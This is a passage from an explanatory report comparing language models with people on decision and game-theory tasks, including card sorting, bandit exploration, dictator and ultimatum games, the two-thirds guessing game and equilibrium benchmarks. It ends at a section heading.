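Li and colleagues treat betting 95% every time as the optimal strategy because it maximises the expected score, but it is also very risky. If you start with 100 points and bet 95% twice, one win and one loss leave you with 9.75 points. With 25% bets, you would have 93.75. Somebody who cares equally about each percentage change in their score (a logarithmic utility) would bet 25% at 6:4 and 75% at 9:1. By that standard, people were right to raise their bets as the odds improved, and betting a steady 90% was a mistake.

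### A hidden rule that changes

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the player matches an item to one of four cards by colour, shape or number, without being told which of these is the rule. Suppose the item shows two red stars, and the cards show one red circle, two green crosses, three blue stars and four yellow squares. If the rule is colour, the red circle is correct. After each match, the player is told only "correct" or "incorrect". After eight correct matches in a row, the rule changes without notice, and the player has to find the new one. Li and colleagues' version lasted 64 rounds.

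GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude and Gemini made more correct matches than people, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as people. People mostly made errors unrelated to the previous rule. The four higher-scoring models made fewer of those, and most of their errors came from applying the old rule after it had changed. Some of these errors are unavoidable. Even a perfect player will usually follow the old rule once more after a change, because players learn of the change only when they are told "incorrect".

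In all three tasks, the models also had the advantage of seeing their past choices and results in every prompt, whereas people saw a results page after each round. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, measured how much such a record helps people on their own version of the Wisconsin task. Their 11 human participants scored 0.78 without a record and 0.84 with one, where 1 is perfect. Differences in memory may therefore explain part of the gap between models and people.

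### What the fitted parameters mean

Li and colleagues fitted a learning formula to the choices in the Iowa task, much as other researchers fitted prospect theory to choices between gambles. The formula converts each result into a subjective value, with λ again measuring the extra weight on losses, and keeps a running value for each deck. In its usual form, the rule after each draw is:

new value of the chosen deck = *A* × old value + value of the latest result

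The values of the other decks are also multiplied by *A*, so they fade while the player ignores them. Li and colleagues call *A* the learning rate, but it works more like memory. A result from ten rounds ago keeps 35% of its original weight if *A* is 0.9, but only 0.1% if *A* is 0.5. Another parameter, choice consistency, works like β in the previous section. A very consistent player almost always draws from the deck with the highest running value.

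All five models had higher learning rates and chose more consistently than people. All except GPT-4o were also more loss-averse. That contrasts with the weak loss aversion that Marks and Vollberg found in newer models choosing between stated gambles. The two estimates are hard to compare, though, because in the Iowa task the loss-aversion parameter λ also reflects how penalties affect learning.

These parameters show how a player can score higher than people while learning less like them. A player who remembers old results and consistently follows them will find a good deck and stay with it. People forget more and return to other decks, which lowers their scores because the decks never change. If a good deck turned bad halfway through, a player with a long memory would be slower to switch, and the human habit of checking other decks could help.

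### The same averages for different reasons

People and models can also make similar choices while learning in different ways. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025), 110 people and two small 2024 models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, chose between two options 100 times. After each choice, they saw what both options had paid, so they had little need to explore. The model figures below are ranges because the researchers presented the history to each model in two ways.

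| Option A | Option B | People choosing B | Models choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 90% chance of 1, otherwise −10 | 71% | 74–90% |
| Always 0 | 90% chance of −1, otherwise 10 | 28% | 14–49% |
| 50% chance of 6, otherwise 0 | 8 whenever A pays 6, otherwise 0 | 91% | 59–96% |
| 50% chance of 6, otherwise 0 | 9 whenever A pays 0, otherwise 0 | 65% | 50–61% |

When the rare outcome was −10 or 10, both people and models usually chose the option with the lower expected value, as if they gave the rare outcome little weight. Prospect theory describes the opposite pattern for choices with stated odds. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

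The models and people differed in their round-by-round choices. A rule that always picks whichever option paid more in the last round matched 78–91% of the models' choices on average, but only 67% of people's. When B has a 90% chance of paying 1, this rule picks B about 90% of the time, even though it doesn't take into account how rare losses are. After B lost 10, the models avoided it for one round and then mostly went back to it.

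People reacted more strangely. Those who had just chosen A were more likely to switch to B after seeing it lose 10 (58%) than after seeing it gain 1 (48%). Horowitz and Plonsky connect such reactions to people's search for patterns in the results, and suggest testing whether models notice patterns that really exist.

*LatentGym* (2026) describes a run of roughly that kind, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved ten bandit problems in a row. The best of five buttons alternated between red and purple. Even with a hint, the model explored the buttons from scratch in each problem, and it earned nothing on two of the ten. This is a single run with no human comparison.

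### Do models explore enough?

Early tests found that models scored highly but explored little. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) used seven psychological experiments to measure ten aspects of behaviour in 35 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 1. In one experiment, the *horizon task*, the player sees four payoffs from two options and then makes either one or six choices. Trying the less familiar option is more useful with six choices left, because the player can use what they learn in later choices.

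Coda-Forno and colleagues discuss seven models in detail. All but one outscored people on the horizon task, but almost none explored as people do. In another task, players earned points by pumping up an imaginary balloon and lost them if it burst. Llama 2 70B and its chat version scored the same on this task, though they took opposite approaches to risk. The researchers ran all the models at a setting that removes randomness from the answers, which probably reduced exploration.

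A chooser can explore at random or deliberately try options it knows little about, which psychologists call *directed exploration*. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, separated the two with a formula that scores each option:

score = estimated payoff + φ × uncertainty + ρ if the chooser picked it last time

A positive φ means the chooser seeks out uncertain options, and a positive ρ means it tends to repeat its choices. As before, a low β means more random exploration.

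One study compared models with people in two existing datasets. In the simpler task, with two options and ten rounds, models that answered without reasoning did more random exploration and less directed exploration than people. Reasoning generally made the models behave more like people, and o3-mini with high reasoning explored uncertain options even more than people did.

The harder task had four options whose payoffs drifted over 300 rounds. People had the lowest regret, though reasoning brought some models, especially Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, close to the human level. Reasoning models still showed almost no directed exploration. Models tended to commit to particular options early, as if the payoffs were fixed, and adjusted only later.

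Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, found even stronger commitment when GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek had to answer with a single letter. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds under each condition. When both options won 25% of the time, the models' choices were roughly evenly split on average. But at the least random setting, the model chose one option at least 80% of the time in 90–97% of games, so averaging over all the games would make these models look much more flexible than they were.

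This rigidity lost the models almost no rewards in these games. When both options are equally good, sticking to one loses nothing. When the options paid off 75% and 25% of the time, the models usually earned about 73 or 74 of an expected maximum of 75 rewards. Sticking to an early choice does more harm when that choice is wrong. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), models spent 50 rounds choosing which of two other agents to give tasks to. They often settled on the worse one within a few rounds and stayed with it.

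Wang, Ward and Zhang report low learning rates, which seems to contradict the high ones in Li and colleagues' study. But their formula is different:

new value = old value + *A* × (latest result − old value)

In this formula, a high *A* means that the latest result largely replaces the old value. A player who gives old results a lot of weight therefore has a low learning rate here but a high one in Li and colleagues' formula. The formula with *A* also has no term for repeating the last choice, so a habit of repetition could look like slow learning.

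### Gathering evidence and using it

Exploration can fail because a chooser collects the wrong evidence or because it draws the wrong conclusion. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) presents a task that separates these two failures. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red and green equally often. The player makes between 2 and 15 presses, which earn nothing themselves, and then names the biased button.

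Every button starts with a 25% chance of being the biased one. If a button shows red once, its chance rises to 37.5%, because 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.375. If it shows green instead, its chance falls to about 6%. The best strategy is to keep pressing the available button with the highest chance and to name the most likely button at the end.

A perfect player would succeed 67.8% of the time. People succeeded about 61% of the time, and the best models, such as GPT-5 mini, did about as well. The researchers then calculated how often each player would have succeeded if they had drawn the best conclusion from the presses they made. Extended reasoning cut the losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but cut the losses from poorly chosen presses by only 3.0 points. Several reasoning models drew conclusions at least as well as people. Every model was worse than people at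 choosing presses, although one difference was not statistically significant.

*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) tested newer models on a simulated laboratory problem. A model had 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates, each represented by a four-letter code. Every measurement contained random error, so a high reading could be luck. The model could use each measurement to test a new candidate or re-test a promising one. The starting candidate had a value of 6.87, and the best had a value of 8.76.

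| | Measurements spent on re-tests | True value of final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 |
| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 |

The simple rule re-tests its best candidate a fixed number of times each round and uses its other tests on similar candidates. It beat every model, but the researchers chose the number of re-tests after seeing which worked best, an advantage the models did not have. On one set of real protein data, however, GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly above the rule, though the lead was uncertain.

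Gemini 3.1 Pro relied too much on single readings. The three models that re-tested most seem to have run out of new candidates to try. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced their re-testing, whereas giving them a summary of their own readings changed it by at most five percentage points. These results show that the models balanced exploring and checking poorly. No people took part, so the results don't show whether people would do better.

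### Model generation or task?

The findings on the Wisconsin task conflict directly. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that every model it tested was substantially less accurate than people, and that the models did not improve as they spent longer under the same rule. It appeared only about two months before Li and colleagues' study, so a new generation of models is unlikely to explain the conflict. The two studies used different models and set up the task differently, and the results don't show how much each difference contributed.

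Haznitrama and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The best matched or outperformed people when the task's cards were described in text, but models generally did worse when they saw pictures of the cards.

Zhang and colleagues and Guiomar and colleagues also found improvements when they increased reasoning on the same task. The task still matters, because models that explored much like people when given two fixed options differed from people when given four changing ones. Differences in models and tasks may explain why Horowitz and Plonsky's small models followed the latest result while Li and colleagues' models relied on a longer history.

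Even a recent model's behaviour can depend heavily on its instructions. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave models three groups of interchangeable software tools and, without warning, changed which group was reliable. The score is the product of the shares of calls that went to the reliable group after each change, so it is high only if the model adapts every time.

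GPT-5.5 scored 0.14, partly because it called several tool groups at once, which wasted calls but usually got the work done. When Ye told it to reuse the last tool that worked and switch groups after a failure, its score rose to 0.86. GPT-5.5 could therefore follow a good strategy for adapting to change, but did not adopt it without being told. The same instruction raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 0.38 to 0.74, but MiMo-V2.5's only from 0.13 to 0.15.

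## How do models play one-shot games compared with people?

Unlike the tasks in the previous section, games involve other players, so a player has to predict what others will do and decide how much to care about what they get. Players play a one-shot game only once, so they can't build a reputation or take revenge.

### Giving, trusting and contributing

Economists use four such games to study generosity and trust.

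| Game | Rules | Prediction if players want only money | Usual human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dictator** | You have $100 and give a stranger as much of it as you like | Give nothing | Many give nothing, many give half, and the average is around a quarter |
| **Ultimatum** | You offer a stranger part of $100, and if they reject the offer you both get nothing | Offer next to nothing; accept anything | Most offers are close to half, and people reject many low ones |
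| **Trust** | An investor sends a banker any part of $100, the experimenter triples it, and the banker returns as much as they like | The banker returns nothing, so the investor sends nothing | Most investors send something, and many bankers return some of it |
| **Public goods** | Four players with $20 each contribute as much as they like, and every player gets half of the total | Contribute nothing | People contribute about half at first |

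The public goods game is a four-player version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player starts with $20, and each dollar you contribute pays 50 cents to every player, including you. If everyone contributes everything, everyone ends up with $40, but you always earn more by keeping your own money.

These predictions assume that players care only about their own earnings. Somebody who cares about the stranger can give away $50 without making a mistake, so the games measure preferences as well as reasoning. An ultimatum offer is the hardest choice to interpret. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) notes that people often reject offers below about 30%, so a large offer may come from kindness or from fear of rejection. Fear of rejection can't explain giving in the dictator game, because the recipient can't refuse.

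### Two GPT models and 88,595 people

The best-known comparison is by Mei, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to play each role in these games 30 times. They compared the results with records of 88,595 people, mostly college and high school students, who had played the same games on MobLab, a teaching platform.

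On average, both models gave more than people did as dictators, ultimatum proposers and bankers, and they also invested and contributed more. GPT-4 gave away exactly half every time, both as proposer and as dictator. The other player can't refuse a dictator's split, so fear of rejection cannot explain GPT-4's offers. Many people took the most selfish option as dictator, banker or contributor, but neither model ever did. The models gave even more when Mei and colleagues asked them to explain their choices or told them that a third party would be watching.

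The "Turing test" in the title compares the model's choice with a random person's, as does the popular-answer score that Saxena and colleagues later used. Both favour models that never vary their answers. GPT-4 won 45% of these comparisons and lost 31%, while GPT-3.5 won 30% and lost 45%.

GPT-4 matched people poorly as an investor, because it usually sent half its money while people tended to send either almost none or almost all of theirs. It also matched them poorly in a five-round prisoner's dilemma, where the two models cooperated in 77% and 92% of first rounds, compared with 45% for people.

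Mei and colleagues conclude that the models acted as if they were maximising the average of their own payoff and the other player's. This rule fits the models' choices well across all the games combined, but poorly in some individual games. The next table compares it with the cruder rule of picking the middle of the range. The last column comes from *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which tested five leading models of mid-2024 on the same games.

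| Choice | Best for combined payoff | Middle of the range | Most common among the five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dictator's gift** | Any amount | $50 | $50 |
| **Investment** | $100 | $50 | About $50 |
| **Public goods contribution** | $20 | $10 | $10 |

A dictator who wants the largest combined payoff has no reason to prefer an even split, because the two players share $100 however it is divided. An investor with the same goal should send everything, because the money triples. The models' choices look more like a preference for equal shares, or a tendency to choose the midpoint. That tendency would also explain why two of the five models usually opened 50 of the 100 boxes in the Bomb Risk Game, though 50 is the number that maximizes expected value.

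But the midpoint rule also has exceptions. When an investment of $50 had grown to $150, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to return $100 rather than the midpoint of $75. A better test would change how much the recipient gets for each dollar a dictator gives away, for example by tripling it. A player who wants equal shares would then give $25, one who wants the largest combined payoff would give all $100, and one who picks the middle would still give $50.

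### How much the models differ

Generosity varies a lot between models. Xie and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro often offered $90 to $99 of its $100 in the ultimatum game but usually split the money evenly in the dictator game. This is odd, since a player who simply wanted to be kind would presumably give just as much in both games. In the prisoner's dilemma, Gemini cooperated 60% of the time, while three of the other models always cooperated.

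In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran each game 100 times with models from four families and compared the results with Mei and colleagues' human data. A dash means the study reports no significant difference from people.

| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dictator's gift** | More | More | – | More |
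| **Ultimatum offer** | – | – | – | More |
| **Lowest offer accepted** | Lower | – | Lower | Lower |
| **Public goods contribution** | – | More | – | Less |

Three of the four models gave more than people did in the dictator game, but only one contributed more in the public goods game, so models are not generous in general. Qwen, for example, gave more than people in two games and less in a third.

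The models differed most as responders. In all 100 runs, GPT-4o answered that it would accept an offer of $1. In the earlier study, Llama 3.1 405B usually required at least $50. It would therefore usually reject an offer of $40, leaving both players with nothing, while GPT-4o would accept it.

When the models had to pick from 21 listed amounts instead of naming their own, their choices changed significantly in 11 of 20 cases. Telling a model to act as someone in a particular occupation changed its choices in about half of the cases.

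None of these models had money at stake, so they lost nothing by giving away an imaginary $50. The same habit could be expensive for a user if a model were negotiating with the user's money.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Choices in the games above depend on both reasoning and generosity, but generosity matters little in the guessing game, also called the beauty contest. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize.

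Suppose you expect the others to pick at random. Their average will be about 50, so you should guess 33. But if they have all worked that out, the average will be 33 and you should guess 22. If they have worked that out too, you should guess 15. Each step is a level of reasoning:

guess at level *k* = 50 × (2/3)^*k*

A level-0 player guesses without thinking about the others, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and a level-2 player responds to level-1 players. The guess shrinks toward 0 as the level rises. Everyone guessing 0 is the Nash equilibrium, because two-thirds of 0 is 0 and nobody gains by changing only their own guess.

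People rarely start at the equilibrium guess of 0. In the economist Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiments, where the guess closest to two-thirds of the average won, the average guess was 36.73. The target was therefore about 24.5, close to a level-2 guess of 22 and far from 0. The best guess depends on how deeply the other players think, so a player who reasons more deeply than they do can easily lose.

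In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) gave five models 16 versions of the game that researchers had already tried on people, and collected 50 answers from each model per version. The models usually guessed lower than people, and so closer to equilibrium. The study does not report how often they would have won, but the human averages roughly indicate the winning number. The table covers Nagel's two versions, where the targets were two-thirds and half of the average.

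| | Average guess, two-thirds | Distance from 24.5 | Average guess, half | Distance from 13.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 2.2 | 19.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 2.5 | 20.4 | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet | 16.2 | 8.3 | 12.7 | 0.8 |
| Gemini Flash | 14.9 | 9.6 | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| Llama | 2.8 | 21.7 | 2.0 | 11.5 |
| People | 36.7 | 12.2 | 27.1 | 13.5 |

Llama's guesses were the closest to equilibrium in both versions of the game, but it was the least likely of the five models to win either. When the target was two-thirds of the average guess, Llama's average guess was further from the target than the average person's. The two GPT models did best in that version because they stopped after about two steps of reasoning. They guessed almost the same numbers when the target was half the average, and Claude came much closer to that target.

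An average close to the target does not guarantee many wins, because the winner has to beat every other player in the group. The average also depends on the prompt's wording. When Alekseenko and colleagues replaced words in the prompt with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average in the two-thirds version rose from 22.2 to 33.5.

### Adjusting to the opponents

The models changed their guesses based on descriptions of their opponents. In one pair of two-thirds games, the prompt described the other players as people with either low or high scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Claude guessed 27.9 on average against the low scorers and 8.5 against the high scorers, while Gemini Flash guessed 24.9 and 0.4. People with high scores do guess lower, so the models were right to guess lower against them, but Gemini probably went too far. Even people at game theory conferences guessed 19 on average, which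 makes the winning number about 12.7.

In the two-player version, the lower guess always wins, so guessing 0 can never lose. If one player guesses 0 and the other guesses 30, the average is 15 and the target is two-thirds of that, or 10, which is closer to 0 than to 30. But against first-year economics students, the five models' average guesses were between 19 and 26, and none of the models mentioned in their explanations for the two-player games that 0 is always safe. People missed this too, including conference audiences, whose guesses averaged 21.7.

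*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models against real human guesses by entering them into recorded MobLab games. Players in these games try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, and learn after each round whether they won. The best models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, won 17% of their sessions. Claude Opus 5 won 16%, GPT-5.6 Sol 10% and GPT-5.4 8%. How good 17% is depends on the size of the groups, because an average player wins about 20% of the time in a group of five and 6% in a group of 18. The models can still be compared with each other. GPT-4.1, a conversational model, won about twice as often as GPT-5.4, a reasoning model, possibly because GPT-5.4 overestimated how strategically its opponents would play.

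People also change their guesses when they know they are facing a model. In a laboratory experiment with £3 prizes, they guessed significantly lower against language models than against other people (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025, *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*). A low guess that loses to people who think they are playing each other might therefore win against people who know they are playing a model.

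Although some studies find that models reason further than people, *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* puts its models between level 0 and level 1 in the same game, below people. The choice of models may explain the difference. Alekseenko and colleagues also tested Llama models of several sizes, and in Nagel's two-thirds game the average guess was 53 for the smallest (1 billion parameters) and 18 for the largest (405 billion).

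### The money-request game

In the guessing game, a model can score well on "rationality" by recalling that the famous answer is 0. The money-request game has no similarly famous answer to recall. Two players each ask for between $11 and $20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly $1 less than the other also gets a $20 bonus.

The obvious request is $20, which is level 0. If you expect the other player to ask for $20, you should ask for $19 and collect $39. If you expect $19, you should ask for $18. There is no resting point, because whichever number you settle on, the other player does best by going one lower or returning to $20. In equilibrium, players must therefore be unpredictable:

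| Request | $20 | $19 | $18 | $17 | $16 | $15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability** | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 25% |

Every request in the table earns $20 on average against someone who plays this way. For instance, asking for $18 earns $18 plus a 10% chance of the $20 bonus. In the original experiment with people, about three-quarters asked for $17, $18 or $19, which corresponds to one to three steps of reasoning.

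In *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates*, Gao, Lee and colleagues (2025) had various models play this game. Nearly all the methods they tried failed to reproduce the pattern of requests that people make. The causes of failure were hard to predict, and included the language of the prompt and the role the model was told to play.

### Noisy choice

Level-k reasoning explains departures from equilibrium by how far ahead players think. Quantal response equilibrium explains them by noise. Players choose better options more often, but not always, and everyone takes everyone else's noise into account. With two options, the formula is the one that researchers use for choices between gambles:

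P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (expected payoff of A − expected payoff of B)))

In a game, your expected payoffs depend on how likely the other player is to choose each action, and those probabilities follow the same formula. The prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report has payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0. If the other player cooperates half the time, cooperating earns you $1.50 on average and defecting earns you $3. With a β of 1, you would therefore cooperate with probability 1 / (1 + e^1.5), or 18%.

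But the other player faces the same choice, so they will also cooperate less than half the time. If they cooperate 18% of the time, defecting beats cooperating by only $1.18, and you cooperate 23% of the time. If you keep repeating the calculation, the answer soon stops changing, and that answer is the equilibrium.

| β | Chance that each player cooperates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 3 | 4% |
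| Very large | Almost 0%, as in the Nash equilibrium |

The chance that a noisy selfish player cooperates never exceeds 50%, because defecting always pays more. Noise could therefore explain why some selfish players cooperate in a single round, but not why a model would cooperate 92% of the time. Cooperation at that rate would require concern for the other player or an expectation of later rounds, and that expectation would have been reasonable in Mei and colleagues' five-round game. Noise also can't explain why GPT-4 gave exactly $50 every time as the dictator, since a noisy selfish player's gifts would vary.

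Researchers can account for such concerns by adding a weight on the other player's payoff to the formula. Xie and colleagues did this and assumed that the partner plays like a typical person, so their formula describes noisy choice rather than an equilibrium. In nearly every game except the ultimatum game, most language models put less weight on their own payoff than people did.

### Measuring depth across many games

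In a paper at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Jia and colleagues compared 22 models in 13 games using truncated quantal response equilibrium, which combines noisy choices with limited reasoning depth. It assumes that each player responds noisily to a mixture of players who think fewer steps ahead. The researchers estimated the average depth that best predicted each model's choices. This distinguishes a model that thinks two steps ahead but sometimes makes mistakes from one that thinks only one step ahead. The reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 ranked highest in most games, but larger models did not always reason more deeply than smaller ones. Describing the player's gender or sexual orientation in the prompt also changed some models' measured depth, although these details are irrelevant to the games.

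Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) explain in *CHBench* why depth of reasoning can be a better measure than winnings. In one example, a player who chooses at random earns 3 points on average while an opponent who responds perfectly earns 0.5, because the payoffs favour the random player's role. A benchmark that counted points would rank the random player higher.

CHBench estimates depth of reasoning from play between six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, in 15 two-player games. Four are classics such as the prisoner's dilemma, and the researchers generated the other 11 at random so that no model could have read about them. A level-0 player chooses at random, and a player at each higher level responds to the level below but sometimes makes mistakes. A model's score is the average level that best explains its choices.

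| | Plain prompt | With a record of past rounds | After talking to an adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.18 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.13 | 1.54 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.05 | 1.09 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 1.03 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-max | 0.68 | 1.15 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.66 | 1.46 | 0.95 |

All six models scored higher when they could see what had happened in earlier rounds. Players could also discuss the rules and their strategy with an adviser, which was another copy of the same model. Talking to the adviser lowered the score of every model except DeepSeek. Liu and colleagues conclude that chat harms strategic reasoning, but the conversation might also have changed what the models were trying to achieve. In the prisoner's dilemma, every level above 0 recommends defecting, so if conversation led two models to cooperate, their cooperation would have to be counted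 as randomness or error under the formula.

### Do models keep the same depth?

People adjust how deeply they reason as they learn about the other players. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that a language model instead associates each type of game with a certain level of reasoning and keeps to that level whatever happens during play.

The evidence comes from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and most of it concerns a ten-round public goods game. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, as a strategic player might, but it did not contribute less in a known final round. Teo takes this to mean that the model recognised the type of game without working through its consequences.

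The guessing game in the same study had only one round, so it could not test whether the models adjust. Its results also fit the theory poorly. Guesses mostly fell as the models got larger, but the largest model guessed 44.44 every time, which is above the human average.

The model probably reached that number by taking two steps down from 100, the highest possible number, instead of from 50. Two-thirds of the average can never exceed 66.67, and if everyone realises this, it can never exceed 44.44. Measured from 50, the model's guess looks shallower than level 1, so a model's estimated depth of reasoning can depend on the starting point the researcher assumes.

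Calling models "static" can also be misleading, because the models Alekseenko and colleagues tested changed their guesses a lot when the prompt described different opponents. A model can adjust to what it is told before a game and still fail to learn from what happens during it. Results from small Qwen models are also weak evidence about the larger reasoning models of 2026.

### Do models play the textbook answer?

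In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo proposes a general explanation for the differences between models and people:

human choice = textbook answer + systematic departure

model choice = textbook answer

The argument is that people cannot do all the calculations game theory requires, so they use shortcuts that push their choices away from the theoretical solution in regular ways. A model's training data includes the solutions to the famous games, so it can repeat them without calculating. If this is right, better prompts would not make models play like people, because models would lack the shortcuts.

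Teo supports this with a table of 15 studies, based largely on their abstracts. The table is weaker evidence than it looks. It lists two of the studies as having no human players to compare with the models. It also includes a study by Barak and Costa-Gomes that measured how people respond to models, which is little evidence of how the models themselves choose.

In the remaining studies, models often depart further from the textbook answer than people do. In the dictator game, the textbook answer for a player who wants only money is to give nothing. GPT-4 gave half every time, and people come closer to giving nothing. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the textbook answer is never to cooperate, but GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time in a 2023 study listed in the table, compared with 37% for people.

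Teo allows the "textbook answer" to be something other than the Nash equilibrium, such as the prediction of a level-k model. This makes the claim harder to refute, but it does not explain how models play the dictator game, where there is no opponent to think about. If the lesson that fair people share equally also counted as a textbook answer, then almost any well-known answer would count, and the theory would no longer predict which one a model will give.

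In Wang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o accepted $1 as a responder, as theory predicts for someone who wants only money, but it gave away $50 as a dictator, which theory predicts such a person would never do.

The guessing game supports Teo's claim best, because most of the models that Alekseenko and colleagues tested guessed closer to the equilibrium than people did. But most of the models still usually guessed well above 0. In the two-player version, they also failed to give the unbeatable answer, which they would have given if they were simply repeating the theory.

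The claim may fit reasoning models better. Teo's table includes a 2024 study of the ultimatum game in which models with stronger reasoning ability played closer to the theoretical solution and less like people. Most of the evidence on giving comes from conversational models released between 2023 and early 2025, so it cannot show whether today's reasoning models would give a stranger half of $100.

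## Can models work out a good strategy in an unfamiliar game?

The games in the previous section are famous, so a model can do well at them by remembering the textbook answer. To test whether a model can work out a strategy itself, researchers need games it has not seen. The strongest models of 2026 play small, newly generated card games almost perfectly. But their choices are often too predictable, and the leading models of early 2026 lost clearly to a top poker program.

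### Three ways to score a strategy

In the simplest test, researchers ask the model to name the equilibrium, then compare its answer with a key. They can also count its wins or winnings in matches, but that score depends on the opponent. For example, someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors breaks even on average against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses every round once an opponent notices the habit.

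Exploitability measures how much the players could gain by switching to their best responses to the proposed strategies. It does not depend on a particular opponent, and it is zero at a Nash equilibrium. The table shows a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each entry is the amount the column player pays the row player, and a minus sign means the row player pays instead.

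| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | $2 | −$1 |
| **Bottom** | −$1 | $1 |

Suppose a model proposes that both players toss a coin. The four outcomes are then equally likely, and the row player wins 25 cents a round on average. A row player who knew that the column player was tossing a coin would always choose Top and win 50 cents, a gain of 25 cents. A column player who knew that the row player was tossing a coin would always choose Right and pay nothing on average, also a gain of 25 cents. The exploitability is the sum of the two gains:

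$0.25 + $0.25 = $0.50

In equilibrium, the row player chooses Top with probability 2/5 and Bottom with probability 3/5, and the column player does the same with Left and Right. Top then earns 2/5 × $2 − 3/5 × $1 = $0.20, and Bottom earns −2/5 × $1 + 3/5 × $1 = $0.20. Neither player gains by switching, so the exploitability is zero.

Doubling every payoff would double the exploitability without making the strategies any worse. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) therefore divide exploitability by twice the range of payoffs. The payoffs here run from −$1 to $2, so coin-tossing scores 0.5 / (2 × 3) = 0.083. The researchers count any score below 0.10 as a success, so a model could succeed at this game by splitting its choices equally without reading the payoffs.

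### Two benchmarks from 2024

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GTBench*, scored models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B by their results in ten games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, an auction and a simplified form of poker. The score is:

(model's points − opponent's points) / (model's points + opponent's points)

In games that one player can win, a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. A model that wins 30 of 50 matches and loses the other 20 scores (30 − 20) / 50, or 0.2.

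One of the opponents was tree search, a standard program that chooses each move by simulating many ways the game could continue. In the four games with no luck and no hidden information, every model scored about −1 against it, meaning it lost almost every match. One of the four was tic-tac-toe, where a careful player can always force a draw. Duan and colleagues found that GPT-4's most common mistake was choosing a move that did not carry out its own plan. GPT-4 also often failed to notice that one move would win or lose the game.

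In most of the games with chance or hidden information, the models scored close to zero against conventional programs, meaning they were about even, and GPT-4 beat tree search at simplified poker. These results are weaker evidence of skill than they seem, because luck narrows the gap in results between good and bad players and each pair played only 50 matches.

*TMGBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) scores models against an answer key. When two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes without ties, there are 144 types of game, including the prisoner's dilemma. The model must list every equilibrium in which neither player chooses at random. A game can have none, one or two of these, and the answer counts only if the whole list is correct.

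GPT-4o got 52% right when it answered at once and 80% when it reasoned step by step. Reasoning models in the benchmark's later results scored higher, with o3-mini at 93% and DeepSeek's reasoning model and Qwen3-32B at 98–99%.

The same games became harder when the researchers replaced the numbers with stories about characters and consequences, such as companies competing for customers. In games with no pure-strategy equilibrium, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 86% to under 22%. Accuracy also fell when a model had to solve up to ten games together, partly because one mistake made the whole set count as wrong.

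TMGBench does not test whether a model can find the right probabilities. For the $2 game above, its correct answer would be an empty list, not 2/5 and 3/5.

### Payoff tables without names

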